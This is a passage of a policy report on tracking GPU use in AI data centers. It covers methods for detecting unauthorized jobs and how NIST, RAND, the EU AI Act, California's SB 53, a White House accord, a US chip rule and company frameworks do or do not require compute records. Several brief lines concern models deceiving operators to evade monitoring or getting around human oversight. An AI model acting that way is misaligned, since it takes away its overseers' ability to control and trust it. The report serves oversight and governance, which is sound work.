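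Re-running part of a job is more practical, because the operator already has access to the code and data. If a user says an experiment needed 500 GPUs for a week, staff can repeat a short section and estimate how long the whole experiment should have taken. If the estimate is much less than a week, staff would have reason to ask what else the job was doing, although inefficient code could also explain the difference.

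Network speed limits suit a cluster that only runs inference. The operator can set them on its network switches, and they would prevent an employee from running an ordinary large training job across many servers. They wouldn't stop a small job that fits within one group of GPUs.

The rhythm detector could also help on an inference-only cluster, but it needs testing on real equipment first. The smallest training runs in the simulations used 20 percent of the AI workload's power, which would be about 2,000 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. Meters on individual racks might detect smaller jobs. On a research cluster, approved training would constantly set off the detector.

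An operator that trusts its own gateway can record outgoing data without the special device that Cankaya and colleagues propose. It can log the size and destination of every transfer and keep copies or hashes of the larger ones. A cloud provider can add up each customer's jobs across accounts without waiting for a shared system, but it won't see what the customer rents elsewhere.

Grid monitoring is mainly a job for utilities and governments, since a company can check its own racks and meters for unlisted servers.

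## What do standards, laws and AI companies' policies require?

As of December 2026, none of the main standards, laws and voluntary agreements on AI security requires a company to account for every GPU-hour on its clusters. They are usually meant to protect model weights, prevent disasters or enforce export restrictions, and they cover GPU use only where it affects that purpose.

### Security guidance from NIST and RAND

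NIST, the US standards institute, has published two guides to securing large shared clusters for high-performance computing (HPC). The 2024 guide, SP 800-223, lists running applications "not aligned with the HPC mission" among the threats to compute nodes. It mentions job logs but doesn't call for a record of GPU use.

The second guide, SP 800-234, became final on May 4, 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. Guo and colleagues took the US government's standard controls for systems of moderate importance and adapted 60 of them to clusters. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), limited users to compute nodes "assigned by the batch scheduler" and instructed administrators not to run ordinary jobs with root access. Because a list of approved software may be impractical where users write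 their own programs, the draft controlled where people can run jobs more than what they run.

The draft gave logging in the management zone the highest priority and logging in the computing and storage zones the lowest. This is reasonable for performance, because thousands of nodes can record the same event and overwhelm the logging system. But a program that bypasses the scheduler leaves most of its traces on the compute nodes, so an operator that follows these priorities could have excellent records of approved jobs but poor records of other programs.

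The standard controls include independent assessment, but NIST's general rules let the assessors come from another part of the same organization. The guide is also voluntary outside government.

The research organization RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a system and suggests preliminary benchmarks for each level, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. It recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring outside teams to test the defenses. No official body certifies that a company has reached a level.

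These measures would make it harder to run a stolen copy of a protected model. They would do less to stop an employee from training a private model from scratch, because that needs no protected weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five more levels and lists 44 ways to attack. It extends the approach to valuable research methods, but it is also meant to prevent theft rather than to track how computing is used.

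### Laws in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

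Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to defend against insiders as well as outside attackers. The recommended measures include restricting access to unreleased weights, keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, and getting independent security reviews where appropriate. The register could help expose a hidden copy of a model on an unlisted server, but it doesn't show which jobs ran on the listed servers.

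The Act also requires developers to document how much computation and time they used to train each model, and to give this information to the authorities on request. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a record of compute use, but it covers only the total for each model the developer has declared, so a private model trained on the same cluster wouldn't appear in it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines.

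California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is more explicit about what happens inside a company. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of how they assessed these risks to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

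SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to monitor its clusters has to do so. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law itself doesn't require companies to log GPU use or control who can submit jobs. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any.

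SB 53 doesn't require companies to report every unauthorized job. A company would have to report a model that deceived it to evade monitoring if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but it wouldn't have to report an employee who mined cryptocurrency.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports list xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

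*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees everyone involved.

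In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The content of the standards is left open.

The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its wording concerns how models behave, so an employee's unapproved job might fall outside it. But a company can monitor all its models "during training" only if it knows about every training run. An auditor should therefore ask how the company compiled its list of runs and whether anyone has compared it with GPU activity.

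### What a data center must know about its customers

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main test. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant compute" to a company headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

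Under the chip rule, compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the chip rule applies to far smaller amounts of compute.

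To comply, an operator needs to know:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether a customer is buying on behalf of another company, since the rule covers compute provided "to or for" the companies concerned
- how much processing power these companies can use, including at other sites that are networked to work as one
- whether any of this has changed, for example because a Chinese group has bought the customer

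Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to a company in Beijing and 400 to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have about 12.7 million units. The operator could miss this if it recorded only billing addresses. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting before January 19, 2027 on how compute is added up, so the details may change.

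Operators can't protect themselves by refusing to ask, because under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and knowledge can be inferred from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Data centers that already provided this much compute to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license.

A customer list and a record of GPU allocations would probably be enough for the operator, who doesn't need to know what a customer's jobs compute. The threshold concerns access, so reserved GPUs may well count even when idle.

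An earlier US rule, from January 2026, allows case-by-case review of some direct chip exports to China on conditions that include verifying customers and controlling remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

### How the requirements compare

| Instrument | Control over who can start jobs? | Records of GPU use? | Outside check? |
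|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-223 (2024, voluntary for companies) | Recommends login and network controls | Describes job logs but doesn't require a full record | No |
| NIST SP 800-234 (2026, voluntary for companies) | Yes, through the scheduler, in the draft | Event logs, with low priority on compute nodes | Independent assessors, who may be internal |
| RAND security levels (2024, voluntary) | Only for systems with protected weights | No complete record | Recommends outside testing |
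| EU AI Act and code of practice (law, with a voluntary code) | Access to weights, but not every job | Total training compute for each declared model | The Commission can investigate; the code adds outside security reviews |
| California SB 53 (law) | Only if the company's framework promises it | No | The state receives risk summaries and can enforce; no required audit |
| White House Accord (2026, voluntary) | Not directly | Not directly | An external auditor, due by December 31, 2026 |
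| US chip rule (2026, law) | Restricts which customers can have large amounts of compute without a license | Not a usage log, but operators need allocations by customer | The government reviews license applications and can investigate |

### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic has described the most ambitious plan for internal records. When it revised its main safety policy in February 2026, it set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. In May 2025, the company had said that it limited how fast data could leave systems holding its model weights and required two people to authorize access to the weights. It didn't claim at the time that its protections would stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to those systems.

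OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a more concrete account of job controls. It describes research clusters that run on Kubernetes, with narrow user roles and admission rules that restrict containers' privileges and network access. The clusters block unapproved outbound connections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, lists outside security audits among its safeguards.

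Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. It also extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It doesn't describe how the company would find a deployment that nobody had submitted for review.

These are the companies' own statements. None of the documents includes the figures an outsider would need to judge the controls, such as the share of GPU-hours matched to approved jobs or the number of unapproved jobs found in a year.

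No published independent audit shows that any of the three companies can account for all of its internal compute. AI companies hire auditors to certify their security under general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Each company chooses which systems the audit covers, often the services it sells, so the certificate may not cover its training clusters. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company. METR tested an argument about the models' behavior and did not audit GPU records.

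### Should compute records be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory records is that existing laws already depend on them. The EU and California define their thresholds as numbers of operations, and a regulator can't check whether a company has crossed one without reliable figures for its training runs. The Accord's auditors will have a similar problem if the company alone decides which runs to show them.

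Apollo Research argues more broadly for oversight inside AI companies, noting that industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals face strict rules on dangerous products before they are sold. It recommends internal usage policies backed by technical monitoring and human review. It also examined more than 20 US and EU laws and proposals and found that some could already cover internal use, depending on how courts interpret words such as "deploy". Apollo's recommendations concern access to models, but a company can't enforce them on a copy it doesn't know is running.

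Voluntary records also give companies a reason not to check carefully for unauthorized jobs. A company that does will find more of them than one that doesn't, and may look worse if it reports them. Requiring the same records from every company would reduce that disadvantage.

Cost is a serious objection only for small clusters. At the data rates measured in the energy study of 756 GPUs, three years of readings from 10,000 GPUs would take up at most about 137 terabytes, which fits on one large storage server. Staff would cost more than storage. If an auditor costs $150,000 a year and GPU time costs $2 an hour, the auditor would add about 4 percent to the cost of running the 219-GPU university cluster around the clock, but only 0.04 percent for Meta's 24,000 GPUs. A law could therefore exempt small clusters, though they would still need ordinary security.

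Confidentiality is a more serious concern because job records can reveal when a company began a large training run, which datasets it used and who worked on it. RAND warns that some valuable research methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and job scripts often contain much more detail. A government database of these records would be an obvious target for spies. It would be safer for companies to keep the detailed records, let auditors inspect them on site, and give regulators only totals and digests that reveal later changes to the records.

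The most serious objection is that an audit could give false assurance. A company could pass with tidy records that omit a server nobody registered or an employee's private model that ran under an approved project. An operator can also falsify its records, and the technical methods for detecting this are still experimental. A legal requirement to keep logs should therefore also require auditors to check the physical hardware and report how many harmless test jobs the company's staff detected.
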